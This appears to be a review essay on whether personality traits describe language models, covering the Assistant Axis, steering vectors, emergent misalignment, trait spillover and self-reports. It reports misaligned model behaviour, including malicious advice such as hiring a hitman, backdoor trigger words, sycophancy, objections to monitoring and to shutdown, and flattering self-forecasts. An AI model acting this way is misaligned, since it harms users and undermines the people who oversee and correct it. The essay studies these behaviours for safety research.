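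In all three models, the leading component ran from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The roles fell in nearly the same order along it in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was 0.03 from one end, on a scale from 0 to 1 set by the most extreme roles, but was somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

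The axis's meaning is not entirely settled. It may partly separate fiction from factual prose, since ghosts and bards speak like characters in stories. *Many Are My Names* (2026) supports this reading. It found that features that push a model from assistant replies towards storytelling also push it towards role-play. The paper uses a similar axis as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true assistant direction.

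Models move along the axis even when no one asks them to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and no system prompt. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation, Llama had drifted far from the assistant end by the time it endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

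The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, though it explained little of the change from one reply to the next. Someone who can read the message can therefore already guess much of what the axis would show, and the word "drift" may mislead if it suggests a gradual slide. It is also unclear how far the reassuring result for coding extends. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer coding sessions, one with 1,242 turns, and found that drift was common but depended heavily on the model. Across 23 models, the average shift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 3. *ContextEcho* scored how assistant-like the replies were and did not use activations, so the two results could both be right.

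To see whether position on the axis predicts harm, Lu and colleagues prompted a model to play a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers to that request at 0.39 to 0.52, so it predicted 15% to 27% of the variance in advance. But position misses some relevant differences between roles. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

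Finally, they tried limiting how far activations could move from the assistant end, a method they call activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection, and *τ* is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is below *τ*, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise it to *τ*. Otherwise, it leaves *h* unchanged. With *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 5, the reply at (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6, so the formula adds 2.4 times *v* and moves it to (4.44, 2.92).

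In Qwen and Llama, capping at several layers cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.) Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same measures, so the results probably make capping look slightly better than it is. But those settings also prevented harmful replies when the team replayed conversations such as the one with the distressed user.

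### Failures away from the original setting

Persona vectors work less well on more demanding tasks. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used Chen and colleagues' method to make 36 vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhyme. They tuned each vector on short general questions and then applied it to summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, though a few, such as writing like a tweet, became stronger. Different AI judges scored the two settings on different scales, which may explain some of the difference. Styles that affect a whole text were easier to steer than local ones such as rhyme, which is mildly encouraging for character traits.

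An average effect can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering helped on average but had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs.

Selectivity is often the weakest point. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) made vectors for five agent traits, including autonomy, persistence and willingness to take risks. All five mainly changed whether the agent asked the user for help or went ahead by itself. The autonomy vector reduced questions to the user from 78% of the agent's tool calls to 5%. The persistence vector increased autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and made the agent less persistent. Yap scored autonomy and deference from the same count of questions, so the two scores had to move in opposite directions, but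 the counts of other actions also rose.

Yap's risk direction explained about 80% of the variance in held-out labels, but steering with it stopped the agent from asking questions and did not make it act. Yap concludes that a direction can predict behaviour without causing it. However, the labels recorded whether a prompt was meant to elicit high or low risk-taking, not what the agent did. The result therefore shows that the model represented the difference between the prompts, which is weaker evidence for a trait than predicting behaviour would be.

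A failed attempt to steer a trait can wrongly suggest that a model has no mechanism for it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two models. All nine traits of a good agent, such as resourcefulness, scored high before steering and hardly rose afterwards, because they had little room to rise. Researchers would have to steer such a trait downwards to test for a mechanism behind it. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to act evil, so the standard method had no evil responses to average over. Zeng and colleagues then took an evil vector from a fine-tuned copy, and it steered the original model towards evil. An evaluator who relied on the standard method might have concluded that the model had no direction for evil.

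The table sets the main results against the four conditions.

| Study | Variation | Forecasting | Transfer | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | After fine-tuning | Yes, for changes from fine-tuning | Yes, from prompted to fine-tuned behaviour | Weak; several traits shift together |
| Wang and colleagues | After fine-tuning | Yes, sometimes ahead of the main test | Yes, across many kinds of bad advice | Partial |
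| Lu and colleagues | Yes, between conversations with simulated users | Moderate, after role prompts | Yes, to jailbreaks and long conversations | Good on four ability tests |
| Sun and Zhang | Only shown with prompts | Not tested | Yes for altruism, mixed for forgiveness | Not tested |
| Yap | Not tested | Only of prompt labels | For some traits | Poor |

The evidence for transfer is the strongest, and it is enough to show that these directions do more than accompany behaviour. Evidence of variation is the most lacking. Lu and colleagues come closest to providing it, but they measured how far a conversation had moved from the default assistant, which doesn't show whether one model's assistant is kinder or more cautious than another's.

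### Can traits do without a known mechanism?

If a personality ascription is informative when it improves predictions, it can be informative without a known mechanism. A farmer can predict which of her dogs will bite without knowing anything about their brains. Psychologists used trait scores to predict behaviour for decades before anyone could connect the scores to the nervous system, and the connections are still patchy. Requiring a known mechanism would also rule out almost every trait that people ascribe to each other.

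The best reply is that a dog can't prepare for the test, whereas developers can train a model on questions much like those an evaluator will ask. A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of what the model will do elsewhere. People also try to make a good impression, but their friends and colleagues see them for years in situations that nobody arranged, while an evaluator may have only a few days with a new model before its release.

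Under these conditions, an internal measurement is valuable if it improves a forecast that already uses the test results. In the earlier notation, *I*(*T*; *B* | *C*) has to be above zero when *T* is the internal measurement and *C* includes the behavioural test scores. The model that cheated on coding problems is the best example so far, because the toxic persona feature had risen while the main test still showed nothing. A stronger demonstration would use released models that nobody had altered for the experiment and check whether the internal measurement predicted later misconduct that the usual tests had missed.

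Internal measurements can't replace behavioural ones, because researchers learn what a direction means by seeing which behaviour goes with it. Developers could also train a model until the measurement looks good. If they penalised activity along one direction linked to harmful behaviour, the model might learn to produce that behaviour through another. This seems possible, because Yap's five vectors had much the same effect despite being almost at right angles to one another. The measurements also require access to the activations, which outsiders have for downloadable models such as gpt-oss-20b but not for the proprietary models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most people who use the proprietary models can check only how they behave.

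## Dispositions created by fine-tuning

Researchers can fine-tune a copy of a language model to show one tendency, then compare its other behaviour with that of the original, which has the same size and pretraining. A change in other traits when training or prompting targets one trait is known as spillover. Psychologists can't make a random half of their volunteers permanently more agreeable to see whether they also become less honest, so they have to compare people who already differ, and who also differ in upbringing, income and much else.

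If a broad trait word fits a model, fine-tuning the model to show one part of the trait should make it show other parts too. These behaviours need not be correlated across the models that companies release.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

In the best-known case, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer in the training data was code with a security vulnerability and no comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who complained about a husband hire a hitman.

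Betley and colleagues measured this emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o rate the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three control groups help to show what caused the change:

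- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they did not volunteer malicious answers in the same way. The insecure-code models mostly still refused explicit harmful requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

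The last control is the most informative because its code was identical. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent suggested by the training examples matters, not just their content.

They also found that, after suitable training, a model can behave badly only when the user's message contains a particular trigger word. An evaluator who didn't know the word would find nothing wrong, however many ordinary questions she asked. A milder dependence on the prompt appeared without a deliberate trigger. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code, which resembles their training data.

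### Does "misaligned" predict more than "trained on insecure code"?

Suppose half of a group of GPT-4o copies have had the insecure-code training and half have not. Knowing which half a copy belongs to gives about 0.11 bits of information about whether its next answer to one of the eight questions will be misaligned, almost the same as the "yielding" label in the earlier example. But this is information about training history, and someone who knows that history and has read the results learns nothing more from being told that the model has a misaligned character.

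The character label predicts behavior better than the training history when that history is unknown or new. Other researchers produced similar misalignment, at rates of up to 40%, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues did it with number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. "Misaligned" describes all of these results, and someone who had seen only the code experiment could have used it to guess the effect of the medical advice. "Trained on insecure code" would also lead to the wrong forecast for models fine-tuned on examples in which the user had asked for the insecure code.

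Beckmann and Butlin describe the result of the fine-tuning as a broadly coherent "evil" persona, but a model that answers 80% of the questions acceptably and refuses most harmful requests fits that description poorly. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and not directed at any goal. A direct test would be to train many copies on the same data with different random seeds, then check whether the copies that gave the most malicious advice on some questions were also the most deceptive on other tasks. If they were, the "evil" label would provide information beyond the training history.

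### Warm models and wrong answers

Many developers want their models to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with checkable answers.

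| Questions | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Training models to be warm raised their error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits only some of the conditions.) Warm models' error rates were about 7 points higher even when the user suggested no answer, so only about 4 of the 11 points can be extra sycophancy.

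The team also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the damage. The warm models also didn't become less capable in general. Apart from the smallest, they did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests as often. However, GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while making the messages friendlier, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If it did soften them, the models learned to soften corrections directly.

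This is good evidence that warmth and accuracy are linked in these models, at least under this kind of training. But if a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27.4%, knowing that it is the warm version provides only about 0.005 bits about whether its next answer is wrong. The increase should still matter a great deal to a company that answers millions of medical questions.

### Models that claim to be conscious

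*The Consciousness Cluster*, by Chua and colleagues (2026), examined fine-tuning on a belief about the self instead of a style. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that claimed consciousness, and the models then expressed preferences absent from that text. They objected to having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about being shut down, expressed a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks.

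The cluster so far consists mainly of things the models say. Knowing that a model claims to be conscious therefore helps predict what else it will say about itself, but these results give little reason to expect the model to resist a shutdown. The connections within the cluster may also come from human writing, in which beings that describe their feelings usually want to go on living.

Ishikawa and colleagues ran a related experiment on five small models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They used 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" and rewarded answers that expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. As a control, they trained other copies with the reward reversed. The models trained to express feelings were less easily swayed by sycophancy-inducing questions than the controls, but did worse on a test of truthfulness. Reversing the reward is a good way to cancel the general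 damage that fine-tuning does, but it means either group could be responsible for a difference, since the control models had learned to sound like machines. Because some training questions were about wanting to exist, the experiment also can't show that a wish for self-preservation arises on its own.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, offer an explanation for such results. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, build on the idea that a pretrained model can simulate a vast range of characters. *The Persona Selection Model* makes four claims:

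1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the assistant is like.
2. Post-training updates this distribution, with each training example as evidence. Hypotheses on which the assistant would have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the text of a conversation also affect which assistant appears.
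4. The assistant's character largely determines behaviour, so the way to forecast an answer is to ask what the assistant would do.

The second claim has the form of Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*c*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

where *c* is a character, *x* a prompt and *y* the answer in the training data. Suppose the starting weights are 98% for a careful helper, 1% for a malicious assistant and 1% for a careless one. The helper writes insecure code in 5% of cases when nobody asks for it, and the other two in 50%. After three insecure answers, the helper's weight has fallen to about 5% and the other two have about 48% each. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters write it equally often, and the weights stay where they were. This reproduces the result of Betley and colleagues' last control.

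The theory leaves open whether carelessness or malice would prevail in this example. The three answers fit both equally well, so the outcome depends on starting weights that nobody has measured. The arithmetic is also only an analogy, because 6,000 such examples would reduce the helper's weight to almost nothing.

Marks and colleagues predict how fine-tuning will generalise by asking what sort of character would give the training answer. They use this to explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names may also state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. They also make the falsifiable, and therefore useful, prediction that training an assistant to deny having a system prompt will make it more willing to lie, but training it to decline to reveal the prompt will not.

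Many of the other successes are explanations after the fact. Marks and colleagues suggest that insecure code could point to a malicious, a subversive or a sarcastic author, which lets a theorist explain several different outcomes. Marks and colleagues also attribute some behaviour that doesn't resemble any character, such as contradictory answers about 3 + 5, to a model's failure to portray the assistant well. That may be correct, but it removes some of the evidence that could have counted against the theory. They do not claim that the theory is complete or that the assistant is a single consistent character.

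### Training a character on purpose

Developers have been trying to choose the assistant's character for some years. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic introduced a method in December 2022 in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2024 the company described character training as an explicit stage of fine-tuning. The constitution is an input to training, so a published description of a model's character is evidence of what its developer wanted. Finding out how the finished model behaves still requires testing it.

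There is less evidence from controlled experiments on whether such training works as intended. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pretraining data and found that the finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse. The warmth study comes closest to testing side effects. Its models became friendlier, as intended, but also made more errors.

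### Twenty-four traits, four methods and three models

All of these studies installed one or two tendencies and looked for particular consequences. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured the consequences systematically. They chose 24 traits, including agreeableness, narcissism, sycophancy, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience. For each trait they wrote 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and removed or rewrote questions that brought out other traits as well. They then tried to raise each trait in four ways:

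- a system prompt that asked for the trait;
- eight examples of the trait placed before the question;
- supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce 50 answers that showed the trait;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and training favoured those that scored highest on the trait.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods, because the base model has no system prompt and the team did not use the eight-example method on Nemotron. GPT-5.6-luna scored each answer from 0 to 100.

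Hunter and colleagues define the spillover from trait *A* onto trait *B* as a difference between two scores:

*S*(*A* → *B*) = (score on *B* after raising *A*) − (score on *B* before)

To calculate a score, they first convert each rating *s* to a logit:

logit = ln [(*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*)]

They then average the logits over the test questions and divide by the standard deviation of the logits for that trait. The conversion to logits stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 50 to 80 adds 1.4 to the logit, while going from 0 to 2 adds 1.6. If the standard deviation is 2, the spillovers are 0.7 and 0.8. So a rare bad behaviour can remain rare even when the spillover onto it is large.

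The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target (the median ratio was 0.27), and they changed more when the target changed more. Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of forecasting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The figures are rank correlations between forecast and actual spillover, over all pairs of different traits.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with actual spillover |
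|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Drift, the average change in *B* when the target was some other trait | 0.58 |
| A system prompt for *A* on the same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for *A* on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
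| The reverse effect, of *B* on *A* | 0.18 |

The human forecast worked better for some traits than for others. The correlation rose to 0.41 for the pairs most strongly related in people, such as narcissism and low humility, but was slightly negative for effects on self-preservation. The human figures are also indirect, because Claude Opus 5.5 produced the full set of predictions from a written summary of the psychological literature. So familiar trait words keep their human connections to some extent, but someone who relied on those connections would often be wrong.

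Claude's forecasts were not clearly better when it was told to reason from the persona selection model, or from any of several other theories, than when it was told to use any method it chose. This is mild evidence against the persona selection model as a practical tool, although a better forecaster might benefit more from it.

### Three factors

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, treating the 73 to 89 altered versions of each model as individuals. They used the 19 traits closest to those in human psychology and found three factors, which accounted for about half of the variance.

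| Factor | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy | None strongly |
| 2 | Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | Honesty and humility, cooperation, following moral rules | None strongly |

The factors were nearly the same in all three models, with a congruence of at least 0.92. This is the experiment's strongest evidence for broad traits, partly because the researchers first subtracted each method's average effect, so the factors are not just a general effect of training. But two of the models are versions of the same model. A standard test for the number of factors also favoured four in Nemotron, and only one or two when the analysis was restricted to runs in which supervised fine-tuning raised a trait.

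The first factor groups sycophancy with narcissism and power-seeking, not with agreeableness. If a fine-tuned model flatters its users, these results suggest checking whether it has also become grandiose, rather than assuming it is gentle.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers looked for matching structure inside a model by measuring how fine-tuning for each of 24 traits shifted the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base. Every pair of shifts pointed at least partly in the same direction, even when the traits were opposites in behaviour. Only one of six behavioural factors reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. Behaviours can apparently rise and fall together without a clear internal direction for each group, or at least without one that this method can find.

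### A label has to beat drift

The figure for drift poses the biggest problem for trait labels. The drift forecast for the effect of *A* on *B* is the average of *S*(*A*′ → *B*) over all the other targets *A*′, so it uses no information about *A* itself. A forecaster who knew only that the model had been fine-tuned, and how it usually responds to fine-tuning, would have reached 0.58, compared with 0.32 for one who knew the target trait and relied on human psychology.

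Whatever trait the researchers targeted, supervised fine-tuning tended to make Qwen3.5-9B claim sentience more (by 0.72 on average), show less care for the user (0.99) and refuse fewer harmful requests (0.56). Training on data meant to elicit no particular trait moved the model in the same directions, though less far. Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished one. Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on almost anything undoes some of the character that post-training had added.

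In the earlier notation, the fact that a model is fine-tuned belongs in *C*, the set of easily obtained facts. Suppose training a model to be honest raises the rate at which it claims sentience by 0.8, and training copies for other traits raises it by 0.7 on average. Only the remaining 0.1 is related to honesty, so "Honest models claim to be sentient" would be a misleading summary even though the measurement was correct.

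The same caution applies to the best forecast in the table. If all three models drift in similar ways, their results will agree even for pairs of unrelated traits. Hunter and colleagues report the forecasts separately, so we can't tell from the 0.71 how well one model's results would predict another's after subtracting drift. That would better measure how much the trait itself contributes.

### Cooperative and more willing to do harm

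On average across the three models, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. From human psychology, we would expect the opposite in all four cases. The models may have learned to go along with whatever someone wanted, which would explain the compliance but not the punitiveness.

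Drift may account for some of this. Qwen3.5-9B became more compliant with harmful requests after most kinds of training, and its average loss of care for the user was larger than the 0.52 that cooperation training produced across the three models. Cooperation training may even have reduced care less than a typical run. A developer would still want to know that the cooperative model is more dangerous than the one she started with, but she shouldn't conclude that cooperativeness caused the change.

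Training a model to claim sentience had the largest effect of this kind, raising self-preservation by 1.10. This result fits what Chua and colleagues found with other models and other training text.

How training for one trait affects others depends on the training method as well as the trait. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had effects on other traits that correlated at only 0.42. With reinforcement learning, the effect of training *A* on *B* predicted the effect of training *B* on *A* moderately well (0.56), but with supervised fine-tuning it did so poorly (0.18). Two models that are equally cooperative on the test questions can therefore differ in their other traits if they were trained by different methods. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is partly right but does not explain this dependence on method.

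A defender of the theory could reply that the two methods supply different evidence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from answers written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which carry traces of that model's character along with the target trait. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own answers. Another experiment gives this reply some support. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other models, and its traits shifted towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with correlations of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B, 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and a non-significant 0.38 for Nemotron. The traces need not be visible to a reader. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences from a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as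 666. It is hard to say what sort of character would write the remaining numbers, so this result is a problem for the persona selection model too.

### One judge, one dataset and one run

Because all three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait, their agreement may partly reflect those answers. If the examples of cooperation happened to be curt, every model trained on them would become curt and might look less caring. Training on new examples by different writers would show how much of the pattern comes from cooperation rather than from the original answers.

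GPT-5.6-luna scored every answer. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed closely on a sample of 1,200 answers (correlation 0.92), but two language models can share assumptions about which traits go together. The researchers only spot-checked the scores against human ratings. In reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6-luna's score was also the reward, so models may have learned whatever else raises that score as well as the trait.

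The team trained each combination of trait, method and model only once, so it's unclear how much of any particular spillover is due to chance. Without repeat runs using different random seeds, nobody can say whether 0.62 for punitiveness is distinguishable from, say, 0.3. The broad results are more reliable because they rest on hundreds of runs. All the tests used short written answers, so they can't show whether a model trained to claim sentience would do anything to avoid a shutdown.

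### Whether fine-tuned models describe themselves correctly

Self-reports are also more likely to be informative in fine-tuned models than in ordinary ones, because fine-tuning creates large differences with a known cause. In 2025 Betley and others trained models to take risks or write insecure code, without describing that behaviour in the training data, and found that the models could describe it afterwards. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that training a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on to a model's weights that researchers use, is enough to produce this ability. The effect was specific to the trained domain, which suggests that the models did not gain a general ability to observe themselves.

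In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning them on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil. Across the 15 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.79.

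That is far better than any self-report of a broad trait in ordinary models. But a malicious answer to "Are you good or evil?" may be another example of the model's malicious behaviour rather than a report on it. A model trained on wrong answers might call itself evil only because it would have answered "good" before that training. This could partly explain why the trivia models rated themselves as more harmful (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the code models did (0.36), although the trivia models actually were more harmful.

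The self-ratings were least reliable after retraining, when a developer would most want to trust them. The trivia models' self-rated harmfulness fell to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, still well above the original models' 0.07. The two smaller models accounted for most of the gap between self-rated and measured harmfulness.

The results are much worse for models that nobody has deliberately altered. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would misbehave in various situations, such as giving in to pushback on questions from different school subjects. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves (0.35)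 predicted its behaviour better than its own did. The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to make the forecasts more flattering.

These results are compatible with the ones on fine-tuned models. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models that ranged from harmless to openly malicious, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model would behave worse, which requires much finer self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models this self-knowledge by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their earlier behaviour.
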